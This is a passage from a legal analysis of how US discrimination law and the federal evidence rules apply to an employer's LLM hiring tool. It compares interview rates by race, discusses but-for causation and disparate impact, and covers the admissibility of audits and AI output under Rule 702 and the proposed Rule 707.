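| Process | Black interview rate | White interview rate | Gap |
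|---|---|---|---|
| The employer's tool | 31% | 38% | 7 points |
| No tool, recruiters alone | 29% | 40% | 11 points |
| An even-handed tool that recommends 35% of each group | 34.5% | 34.5% | None |
| Another tool on the market, recommending 33% and 37% | 33.1% | 35.9% | 2.8 points |

The employer will argue that people alone would have discriminated more, and that its tool got 20 more Black applicants an interview. Binkyte and colleagues would call this the "but-for algorithm" comparison, and on these figures it favours the employer. The employer has done some good, and a court that simply banned the tool would make things worse for Black applicants.

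But the reply doesn't answer a claim of discrimination. The *Bostock* test changes only the applicant's race, and an applicant with a white name still does seven points better. The "same decision" defence under Title VII likewise requires the employer to show what it would have done without the *trait*. If the recruiters would have rejected Marcus without the tool because he is Black, then his race is a but-for cause of his rejection with or without the tool, and the employer's defence would admit discrimination by its recruiters.

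The employer's argument is stronger in a disparate-impact case, where the claimant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. If the practice is "using an LLM", the employer can fairly ask what the disparity would be without one. Courts have usually compared how the groups fared under the challenged requirement. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court did this with the diploma rule and did not ask whether Duke Power's foremen would have made more prejudiced decisions without it. I think courts should do the same here, because otherwise the more an employer had discriminated in the past, the easier its defence would be.

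Later in the case, the claimant could propose the other tool on the market as a less discriminatory alternative, since it would cut the gap from 7 points to 2.8. The claimant would also have to show that it picks good employees and that recruiters would follow it about as closely as the current one.

Comparison with the even-handed tool gives the best estimate of the group's total loss. With the same total number of interviews, Black applicants would have received 345 under that tool, 35 more than they got. That is half of the 70 in the earlier calculation, which assumed that the employer would interview more people. If recruiters had a fixed number of slots, each extra interview for a Black applicant would have meant one fewer for a white applicant. An expert calculating class-wide losses should therefore find out whether the number of slots was fixed.

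### Getting the evidence in front of a jury

A US federal judge decides whether a jury can hear this kind of analysis under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The expert's testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, use reliable methods, and apply them reliably to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has stated that the party calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets all of these requirements. Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts the rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury.

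Judges are more likely to object to the inputs than to the arithmetic, which should pass easily. They may exclude an audit of a newer version of the model, or a reliance effect from a laboratory experiment, because it does not concern this employer's decisions. If an expert tells the jury that there is a "78% chance" without explaining that the figure assumes equally strong candidates, the other side may object that the method does not fit the facts. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), a case about race and pay, the Supreme Court held that leaving some variables out of a regression normally affects its weight, not its admissibility. Claimants still cite *Bazemore*, but since 2023 they can't count on it to excuse a serious omission.

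An audit tests the employer's LLM, so the model's errors and biases are evidence and the expert does not have to defend its reliability. If the expert uses a second LLM to judge whether thousands of summaries sound favourable, the expert must show that this second model measures what it is supposed to. A judge should expect to see checks like those Rickman ran on his scoring programs, one of which he discarded.

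Witnesses without expertise are harder to deal with. Marcus could paste his CV into a public chatbot, change the name, and tell the jury what came back. In an abstract reproduced in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, the law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no current rule squarely prevents ordinary witnesses from repeating an AI's conclusions. He proposes treating AI statements as hearsay, which witnesses generally cannot repeat in court. Hearsay covers only statements offered to prove that they are true, so Marcus could still tell the jury what the recruiter saw on the screen. He would be using it to show its effect on the recruiter, which matters whether or not it was accurate. The employer would have more trouble using the same recommendation to prove that Marcus was a weak candidate.

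The federal committee proposed a different solution, a new Rule 707 that would apply the requirements of Rule 702 to AI output offered without an expert. It published a draft in August 2025 but declined to advance it in May 2026 after mixed comments. Its revised draft ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, but allows other proof, such as convincing validation tests, in exceptional cases. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that in June the committee above it sent the rule back for further study.

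Proposed Rule 707 may never take effect. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium planned for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, Rule 702 governs the experts on both sides, and judges must assess home-made chatbot tests under the general rules on relevance and unfair prejudice.

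The draft's explanatory note still gives lawyers useful questions to ask an employer that offers its tool's rating as evidence of merit. Under the note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether its output can be reproduced, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result unless validation studies show a low error rate. An employer that has never compared its model's ratings with how people later performed in the job would have no such study.
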